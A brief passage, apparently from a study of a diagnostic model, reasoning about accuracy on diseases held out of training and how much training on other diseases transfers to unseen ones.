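Leaving a disease out of training lowers accuracy by 11 points on average. If the lists are the same length, one model being better than the other by the same amount on every disease doesn't change this average, because the advantage increases the difference on one list and reduces it equally on the other. The two scores on unseen diseases average 37%, so if the base model scored 30% on both lists, training on other diseases would still have added 7 points.
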